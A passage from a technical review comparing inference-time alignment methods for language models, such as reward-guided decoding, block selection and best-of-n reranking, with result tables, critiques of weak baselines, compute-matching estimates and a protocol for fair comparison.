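| Qwen3-8B, Anthropic dialogue | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, Anthropic dialogue | −0.24 | no gain | – | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, Reddit | 1.62 | no gain | – | 2.97 | 3.29 |

Shaping raised the reward wherever the researchers tried it, including with ARGS on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. But plain Controlled Decoding gave no gain with Llama3-8B-Instruct, so the researchers used Anthropic's dialogue data to look for the cause. They first trained the value function on ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts, scored by a Skywork reward model. The guided model's reward fell quickly as the guidance weight rose, even at low weights. Rescoring the same answers with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter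 reward model, stopped the steep fall, but the best gain was only 0.06. Doubling the training data did not help, nor did other learning rates or value-function architectures, including the one that had worked with Qwen.

The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of Controlled Decoding in this setting. They suggest that the value function fails to generalise because Llama's answers to the training prompts differ too much from its answers to the test prompts, but they did not test this. ARGS improved the same model with the same Skywork reward model, so the learned value function is the most likely weak point.

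The result contradicts the original paper less than it may seem, because Mudgal and colleagues' own gains in helpfulness came mainly from selecting blocks.

### Changing the reward model

Reward models trained on different data often disagree. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* used public reward models to rank ten Qwen3-8B answers to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen ordered 40% of answer pairs differently (random rankings would differ on 50%) and agreed on the best answer for only 20% of prompts (10% would be expected by chance). UltraRM and Skywork-Llama were closer, ordering 31% of pairs differently and agreeing on the best answer for 36% of prompts. Best-of-10 with one of these reward models may therefore select an answer to which another gives only a middling score.

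Shaping still helped when a different reward model scored the outputs. When ARGS used Skywork-Qwen for guidance, shaping added 0.10 to the Skywork-Qwen score and 0.06 to the score from UltraRM, which was not used for guidance. The two scales are not comparable. The test did not include the unguided model, so it doesn't show whether guidance itself raised the UltraRM score.

The researchers ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B with guidance weights from 0.5 to 2 and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the unguided model. As the weight increased, the reward kept rising, but the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer better than or equal to the unguided one fell below 40%. GPT-4 therefore strictly preferred the unguided answer on more than 60% of prompts. Capping the reward at 2 prevented the decline.

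*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to see the effects of task and reward model separately. Its method, AISP, adds random noise to the base model's internal state just before the model computes the next-token probabilities. In each of 32 rounds, AISP generates 32 complete answers, scores them, and shifts the average of the noise towards the values that led to high rewards. It then returns the best of all 1,024 answers. The natural baseline is best-of-1,024, which generates the same number of answers but doesn't use the scores of earlier answers to guide later ones.

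The AISP experiments covered three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, with either UltraRM or another reward model, Eurus, choosing the answers. According to the paper, UltraRM scored the final answers, which would make it a held-out scorer whenever Eurus chose them. The table shows AISP's lead over best-of-1,024 in mean reward, averaged across the three base models.

| | UltraRM chooses | Eurus chooses |
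|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Changing the dataset removed about two thirds of AISP's lead over best-of-n, changing the reward model removed more than half, and changing both removed almost all of it. The two methods were also close when GPT-4 judged the responses. Counting ties as half a win, AISP's average win rate against best-of-1,024 was 53.8% on Reddit and 51.2% on Anthropic's data. AISP's reward was below that of best-of-n in the early rounds, so it also needs many samples.

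### From dialogue to translation

RE-Control, a guided decoder from 2024, trains a value function on the base model's internal state. At each token, it adjusts that state to raise the predicted reward. In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues re-ran RE-Control with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reward models they trained themselves. They could not train the value function well on Anthropic's dialogue data, but they report that RE-Control performed well on translation.

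Wang and colleagues' translation results are more mixed. The task was to translate passages of Chinese literature into three languages, and the table gives scores from an automatic quality measure. TMPC, their own method, generates several complete answers, stores the segments that score well, and has the model write new answers that build on them.

| Method | English | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
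| Base model | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| RE-Control | 86.4 | 85.0 | 87.2 |
| GenARM | 61.2 | 55.7 | 61.0 |
| ARGS | 64.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| DPO | 90.2 | 82.2 | 93.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.5 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| TMPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |

In translation, RE-Control beat the base model only in English. GenARM, which had tied with DPO in dialogue, scored far below the base model in all three languages. More than a third of the sentences had no match between source and translation. Wang and colleagues blame errors that build up when a decoder chooses one token at a time.

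Best-of-60 also scored below the base model in Russian and German, even though it chooses only among finished translations. The training data for the reward model may explain this. Wang and colleagues built preference pairs from translations by Llama, Gemma and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's version was preferred in 91% of the Russian and German cases, but in only 63% of the English ones. A reward model could do well on such pairs by recognising GPT-4o's style, so the validation accuracy of 88.5% does not rule out this explanation. Recognising that style would help little in ranking 60 translations by the same Llama model.

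TMPC improved translation in all three languages with reward models trained on the same data. However, the model scored 92.7, 90.4 and 91.0 when it only drafted a translation and then rewrote each sentence separately, so most of TMPC's gain may come from revision.

Differences in code also affect re-runs. Kanai and colleagues found that RE-Control's public code left out a preprocessing step for Anthropic's data. This step removes the dataset's own answer from the prompt and adds speaker labels. A team re-running the method with the unchanged code would have tested it on different inputs.

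### Block selection on newer models

Quamar and colleagues, whose block selection beat best-of-30 in dialogue, ran the same comparison on three more datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, which could not declare a tie, preferred each method's answers to the base model's ordinary ones, averaged over their eight models. All three methods generated the same number of tokens. The last column averages three schedules that try more candidates in the early blocks.

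| Task | Best-of-30 | Blocks, equal candidates | Blocks, more candidates early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 70.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| Harmful questions | 79.1% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Positive film reviews | 80.8% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.1% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

The lead over best-of-30 held on every task, and most of it came from selecting by block. The uneven schedule, the paper's main proposal, added only 1.2 to 1.6 points.

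These win rates depend on what the judge, GPT-4.1, was told to prefer. In dialogue, it was told to consider only harmlessness, so an evasive answer could beat a useful one. In mathematics, it was told to prefer correct answers and, among those, longer and more detailed explanations, so the last row does not measure accuracy. For three of the eight models, block selection and best-of-30 both lost to the model's ordinary mathematics answers. Quamar and colleagues suspect that the reward model was bad at scoring multi-step reasoning. They also note that some models do not mark their steps, which leaves the reward model fewer places to score.

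Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, combine block selection with gradient guidance. Their decoder, GGRO, intervenes only where the base model is very uncertain about the next token. It uses the gradient of the reward model's score to choose a token to insert there, then lets the base model write until the next uncertain point. It generates several candidate segments this way and keeps the one with the highest reward.

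The table compares GGRO with earlier methods on Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters, listing the larger model's result first. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the helpfulness of dialogue answers, apparently out of 10. The other two columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions. CBS is the block search from *Weak-to-Strong Search*.

| Method | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
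| Unguided | 8.03 / 7.66 | 84.0% / 80.0% | 44.1% / 39.5% |
| ARGS | 8.12 / 8.09 | 92.0% / 84.0% | 51.4% / 37.3% |
| CARDS | 8.41 / 7.71 | 91.8% / 82.8% | 50.3% / 40.1% |
| CBS | 8.39 / 7.91 | 90.5% / 87.5% | 51.2% / 41.0% |
| Best-of-64 | 8.67 / 8.11 | 92.8% / 86.0% | 52.5% / 44.2% |
| GGRO | 8.75 / 8.11 | 94.3% / 86.0% | 54.0% / 44.6% |

GGRO's lead over best-of-64 is small with the larger model and almost disappears with the smaller one, which also had a weaker reward model. A smaller n might have scored higher than best-of-64 in less time. In a separate test with 2 to 48 samples on MMLU-Pro questions, the accuracy of best-of-n peaked and then fell as n grew, while its reward kept rising. The comparison also lacks a majority vote, which is an obvious baseline for multiple-choice questions.

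Without the gradient, GGRO becomes ordinary block selection. Removing it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.1 points on MMLU-Pro. Most of the improvement over the unguided model therefore comes from selection, as in Quamar and colleagues' experiments.

Best-of-64 beat CBS in five of the six comparisons in the table. With the larger model, CBS also took longer to run than best-of-64 on all three tasks. In the paper that introduced it, CBS beat best-of-n in all ten comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The tasks were different here, and the scorer had probably changed from the log-ratio of two small models to an ordinary reward model.

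### Weak baselines

Comparing a baseline with the original base model quickly shows whether the baseline is weak. In Wang and colleagues' Russian test, DPO scored 82.2 and the base model 86.3. A method could beat that DPO model and still score below the base model, so such a win is almost no evidence of how the method compares with DPO in general. DPO raised the German score by 4.5 points, which suggests that the Russian run went wrong. Supervised fine-tuning is the more useful retrained baseline here, and TMPC beat it in English and Russian but lost to it in German.

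Guided decoders such as ARGS can also be weak baselines. Wang and colleagues kept its original guidance weight of 1.5 but used a new reward model, so its collapse in translation may partly reflect a poor choice of weight. They also tried a version of ARGS that samples tokens and picks the best of several answers, but it did no better.

Kanai and colleagues tuned ARGS's reward weight from 0.00001 to 1,000, but on only ten prompts. At the lowest weight, ARGS is practically greedy decoding, so good tuning should keep it from doing much worse than the base model. Yet with Vicuna-7B on Reddit data, it scored −11.97, compared with −5.67 for RE-Control. The ten prompts may have led to a poor choice of weight. ARGS did much better in the reward-shaping experiments, where the weight was tuned separately for each setting, and it beat the unguided model in five of Lin and Zhang's six comparisons.

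A baseline can beat the base model and still be weaker than it should be. Quamar and colleagues compared block selection with DPO on Anthropic's data, measuring each against the fine-tuned model that both started from. With a Llama model, block selection won 78.7% of comparisons and DPO won 72.3%. With a Mistral model, the figures were 81.3% and 80.0%, a difference well within sampling error. DPO clearly improved on the starting model, but the runs trained only low-rank adapters, for a quarter of one pass through the data, and the paper lists a single configuration. More training might have closed the gap.

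In the paper's other results, block selection also did better than a stronger, fully trained DPO model, though the comparison is rough. GPT-4.1 judged several small models against Llama-405B on the same task. The fine-tuned Llama 8B model won 64.6% of the time, its public DPO version 70.9%, and the fine-tuned model with block selection 84.3%. But the public DPO model learned from general preferences, while GPT-4.1 judged only harmlessness, which was close to what the reward model for block selection had learned to score.

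Quamar and colleagues give sensible reasons for their choice of baselines. They applied DPO to existing fine-tuned models, which is standard practice. They did not fine-tune on Anthropic's preferred answers because the dataset's creators advise against it. For film reviews, they used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO because the positive and negative reviews do not continue the same openings and so can't serve as preference pairs.

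The papers on reward shaping, AISP and GGRO include no DPO or PPO baseline. The omission is easiest to defend in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, which asks which version of a reward works best in a given decoder. Kanai and colleagues (AISP) and Lin and Zhang (GGRO) present their methods as alternatives to costly retraining, so a retrained baseline would have been more relevant. Kanai and colleagues also left out Transfer-Q because it can require a second reward model. Lin and Zhang left out a similar decoder that intervenes at uncertain tokens because it needs a small model that has already been aligned. Both exclusions keep the inputs equal, but they leave out methods that a user with those extra models could choose.

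## When guidance beats reranking at equal compute

In most published comparisons, best-of-n used several times as much computation as guided decoding. Token-by-token guidance would therefore probably do better against best-of-n at equal compute than it did in those comparisons, although few studies have tested this directly.

### The main studies converted to matched n

The papers don't report matched n, the n at which best-of-n uses as much compute as guidance. The estimates below apply the formula to the papers' model sizes, count only answer tokens, and assume the scorer uses a cache.

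| Method and task | Scorer size, relative to the base model | Candidates per token | Matched n (estimate) | n tested | Result for guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAS, summaries | Same | 20 | 19 | 128 | Level |
| VAS, dialogue | Same | 20 | 20 | 128 | Level |
| PARGS, summaries | 43% | 10 | 3.7 | 10 | Level |
| PARGS, dialogue | 5% | 10 | 1.4 | 10 | Lost |
| PARGS, varied instructions | 19% | 10 | 2.4 | 10 | Lost |
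| Q♯, mathematics | 12% | 20 | 3.1 | 8 | Lost |
| GenARM, varied instructions | 10% to 100% | One pass | 1 | 16 | Won |
| EFT, varied instructions | Two models, each 10% or 100% | One pass each | 1 | 4 or 16 | Lost or level |

For VAS on summaries, the matched n is (1 + 20) / (1 + 0.11), or about 19. Han and colleagues guided a 7-billion-parameter model with a value function of the same size, but ranked the best-of-128 summaries with a 0.78-billion-parameter reward model. The estimate is sensitive to prompt length, because they asked for one-sentence summaries and the models read far more text than they wrote. For a 500-token article and a 30-token summary, matched n would be about 32 if the reward model could read the article once for all candidates, and about 13 if it had to reread it for each one.

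The tie with best-of-128 does not show how best-of-19 would have done. If rewards follow a normal distribution, best-of-19 achieves about 71% of best-of-128's gain in reward. If GPT-4's preference shrinks in proportion, best-of-19 would beat the base model about 69% of the time, compared with 75% for VAS, and would lose to VAS about 57% of the time. But if best-of-128's extra samples mostly exploited errors in the reward model, best-of-19 might have matched or beaten it.

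Best-of-n gets more samples if the methods are matched on time instead of computation. Best-of-128 took 4.4 times as long as VAS, even without counting scoring time, so if its time grows in proportion to n, best-of-n could draw about 29 samples in the time VAS took.

For PARGS in dialogue, the compute-matched n of 1.4 comes from the operation counts of Rashid and colleagues, which assume a cache that their DeBERTa scorer can't use. Without the cache, the matched n is about 19 for an 80-token answer, so PARGS lost to a method that used less compute.

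The estimate for varied instructions is more reliable because the scorer, Phi-1.5, reads text from left to right and can use a cache. PARGS used about a quarter of best-of-10's computation and achieved 29% of its reward gain. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-2 would achieve 37% of that gain with slightly less computation than PARGS. Reranking would therefore probably have won at equal compute too, at least on reward.

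With a one-pass scorer, the compute used for guidance would allow best-of-n only one sample, which leaves nothing to rerank. Guidance therefore beats reranking at equal compute whenever it improves the base model at all. GenARM improved its base model in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. EFT barely improved the chat models it guided, so users of those models would have needed more compute for extra samples to get a real improvement.

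Scoring fewer candidates reduces the compute that guidance needs, often with little loss. At a guidance weight of 2, PARGS had a reward of 3.72 on summaries with five candidates and 3.88 with ten, a difference within the margin of error. Using five instead of ten lowers matched n from 3.7 to 2.2. VAS also worked well with ten candidates instead of 20, which lowers its matched n to about 10.

### Tests at similar compute

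In the most direct test, Berdoz and colleagues compared AAD with best-of-2 from the same DPO model, using about the same compute. They also tested EFT with the same two models. AAD had a higher average reward than best-of-2 in all 24 combinations of dataset and model. EFT had a higher average reward in 20 and a lower one in the other four, which all used Anthropic's dialogue data.

GPT-4's judgments varied more. For models trained on the Skywork data, GPT-4 preferred AAD to best-of-2 in 73% to 78% of comparisons. For models trained on Nectar, the figures were 76% and 72% for the two Llama models, but only 48% and 50% for the two Qwen models.

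Some of AAD's lead probably comes from the random sampling in best-of-2, as in the human study. With the smallest Qwen model on Skywork, best-of-2 scored −5.18, while a single greedy answer from the same DPO model scored −3.73. Sampling at a lower temperature would have made best-of-2 a stronger baseline.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for guidance by guiding only some tokens. Its decoder, SIA, measures the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which is high when several tokens are about equally likely. It uses the value function only when the entropy exceeds a threshold and otherwise samples as usual. In the main experiments, the models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and each value function was as large as the model it guided. Guiding about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 in most settings,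 on prompts that tested harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness.

If B is again the base model's computation per token, SIA with ten candidates uses about 3.8 B when it guides 20% of tokens: 1 B for the base model, 2 B for scoring the candidates, and 0.8 B for running the value function on the unguided tokens. Best-of-8 ranked by the same value function uses 16 B. Best-of-n would therefore match SIA's compute at an n of about 1.9, yet SIA tied with best-of-8, which used roughly four times as much computation.

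However, the design put best-of-8 at a disadvantage. Best-of-8 sampled from the 40 most probable tokens, while SIA sampled from the top ten. Many of the tested models were small and had no fine-tuning, and such models tend to write worse text when they can choose less likely tokens. Best-of-8 also ranked answers with the value function instead of the 8-billion-parameter reward model that had supplied the training scores.

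The value function may be a particularly poor ranker because of its training loss:

(average of V(x, y₁…yₜ) over all positions t − r(x, y))²

The new loss requires only the average of the value function's predictions to match the reward, while the CD-FUDGE loss requires every prediction to match it. Hu and colleagues found that CD-FUDGE's predictions became almost constant after the first few tokens, so they gave little guidance later in the answer. With the new loss, the predictions could vary. When the researchers inserted the words "Banana elephant purple" halfway through answers, the Qwen3-1.7B value function scored them almost five standard deviations below the surrounding text, compared with about 1.3 for a value function trained with the CD-FUDGE loss. But the new loss no longer requires the value function to predict the final reward from each prefix, so the usual theory of guidance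 doesn't apply to it, and its score for a finished answer may be unreliable.

A reward model not used in training scored the results, but it belongs to the same Skywork family as the one that was, so the two probably share some errors. A smaller check with GPT-4o showed similar trends. Guiding every token, which takes the most compute, often gave worse results than guiding 20% to 80% of tokens.

*FastGuide* (2026) compares the methods by running time instead of number of operations. It studies diffusion language models, which don't have to generate tokens from left to right. Ordinary guidance beat best-of-n by 0.6 to 1.0 reward points but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. A faster version took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as best-of-n and still beat it by 0.1 to 0.65 points.

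Block selection has a better record at equal compute than token-by-token guidance, as experiments by Quamar et al. and Wang et al. showed. *KARL* (2026) applies search over long blocks to an agent that looks up information. With a weighted vote, the agent scored 70.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, higher than the level at which parallel sampling stopped improving. Returning only the highest-valued answer did worse than voting.

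### Errors at each token or more samples

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes two baseline algorithms that show the trade-off. The first samples complete answers and accepts each with probability proportional to its final weight, which requires no value estimates but may take a huge number of attempts. The second uses a value function's estimates to accept or reject one token at a time. It generates only one answer, but any mistaken token stays in the text.

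Suppose a good answer requires ten independent choices, and the base model gets each one right half the time. Then only one answer in 1,024 is good, so best-of-5 finds a good one 0.5% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. A guided decoder that gets each choice right 95% of the time writes a good answer 60% of the time. It beats best-of-5 if it gets each choice right more than about 59% of the time.

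If answer quality depends on only one such choice, best-of-5 succeeds 97% of the time, and the guided decoder would have to get that choice right 97% of the time to match it. Guidance has the largest potential advantage when quality depends on many choices that the value function can score separately. Reranking is hard to beat when a few samples are likely to include a good answer.

### Conditions that favour each method

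The table lists the main practical conditions and how well the evidence supports them.

| Condition | Favours | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer is small or needs one pass | Guidance | Cost calculated, quality partly tested | With a 1B value function and a 7B base model, VAS beat the base model 68% of the time at a matched n of 3.6. Nobody tested best-of-4. |
| The reward is predictable early in the answer | Guidance | Tested indirectly | Token guidance did well on length and sentiment but worse on helpfulness. |
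| The base model is much larger than the scorer | Guidance | Partly tested | GenARM beat best-of-16 at 70B, but best-of-16 used a different scorer. |
| Users read the text as it appears | Guidance | Inferred | Best-of-n can show nothing until all n answers are complete. |
| The value function is noisy | Reranking | Tested | In Controlled Decoding, best-of-n with the original reward model beat token guidance on helpfulness. |
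| The reward depends on the whole answer | Reranking | Mostly inferred | A reward model agreed with people on 80% of complete summaries but on at most 50% of unfinished ones. |
| The GPU has spare parallel capacity | Reranking | Inferred from hardware timings | A GPU can write several answers at once, but guidance has to alternate between two models. |
| Token probabilities are unavailable | Reranking | Follows from the method | Best-of-n needs only finished text. |

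The most common reason to choose guidance is a large base model, because each extra sample then takes a lot of compute. Hu and colleagues also guided a 14-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter value function. Guiding 20% of tokens with ten candidates used only as much compute as best-of-n with an n of 1.4. They often got the best results by guiding an even smaller share of tokens than when the two models were the same size.

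Without token probabilities, there is little reason to replace tuned best-of-n with another way of choosing among complete answers. Sriraman and Block prove a guarantee for tuned best-of-n, and also prove that earlier alternatives, designed to maximise expected reward, are suboptimal for win rate. Block selection is still an option if the API can continue a given text.

### When retraining beats both

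Retraining is the best choice when one stable reward serves many queries and the developer can change the model's weights. In the closest comparisons, FaRMA and GenARM only matched retrained models and used more compute per answer.

With SIA guiding 20% to 40% of tokens, pre-trained Qwen3 models matched or beat the official instruct versions on most of the benchmarks. But the guided models used 3.8 to 5.6 times as much computation per token. Their value functions were also trained with a reward model closely related to the one used for evaluation, which gave them an advantage over the instruct versions. Guided Llama 3 models matched their instruct versions only on safety.

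A developer can also use guidance to create training data. Berdoz and colleagues trained a DPO model on 10% of a preference dataset, then trained it again on new pairs in which AAD's answer was preferred and a random sample from the DPO model was rejected. After they repeated this process, the model's reward with ordinary decoding came close to that of a model trained on the full dataset. The developer then needs guidance only during training, not on every query.

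### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following design would compare the methods for a fine-tuned chat model with 7 billion parameters.

1. **Use one reward signal.** Train a 1-billion-parameter reward model and use it to rank best-of-n, reward PPO, label answer pairs for online DPO, and train a 1-billion-parameter value function.

2. **Match the computation.** With these sizes, matched n is (7 + k)/8. Guidance with 17 candidates costs the same as best-of-3, and guidance with 25 candidates costs the same as best-of-4. Count scoring as well as generation, which the fixed-throughput test in Controlled Decoding did not do. Also run best-of-n at 2, 8 and 16 to see whether more samples help. Best-of-3 costs 3.4 B per token, enough to run an unguided model with 24 billion parameters, so include one if it is available.

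3. **Tune every method equally.** Give each method 12 configurations on a separate set of prompts and choose the one with the highest win rate according to the judge, not the highest reward. Han and colleagues gave every baseline at least as many configurations as their own method. Offer all methods the same sampling settings, including greedy decoding where possible. If a retrained baseline scores below the base model, fix the training before comparing anything with it.

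4. **Plot reward against KL.** Run the guided decoder and the retrained models at five strengths each and estimate KL from samples. For best-of-n, use an estimator based on the base model's probability for the selected answer instead of the upper bound. Best-of-3 has a KL of at most 0.43, and a guided decoder with the same computation may move much further from the base model. Report the results at equal compute and at equal KL separately.

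5. **Score the answers with a held-out model.** Choose one that another team trained on different data, and check that it can rank answers to the same prompt.

6. **Control the judge for length and order.** Show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Publish wins, ties and losses, along with a win rate that counts ties as half and a length-controlled one.

7. **Use at least 800 test prompts.** If one method truly wins 55% of direct comparisons, about 780 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting its lead over 50% at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 prompts, the chance is about 41%, and with the 100 prompts in the PARGS experiments it is about 17%. Comparing each method only with a common baseline takes roughly 1,500 prompts to detect a 5-point difference between their win rates, so compare the main methods directly.
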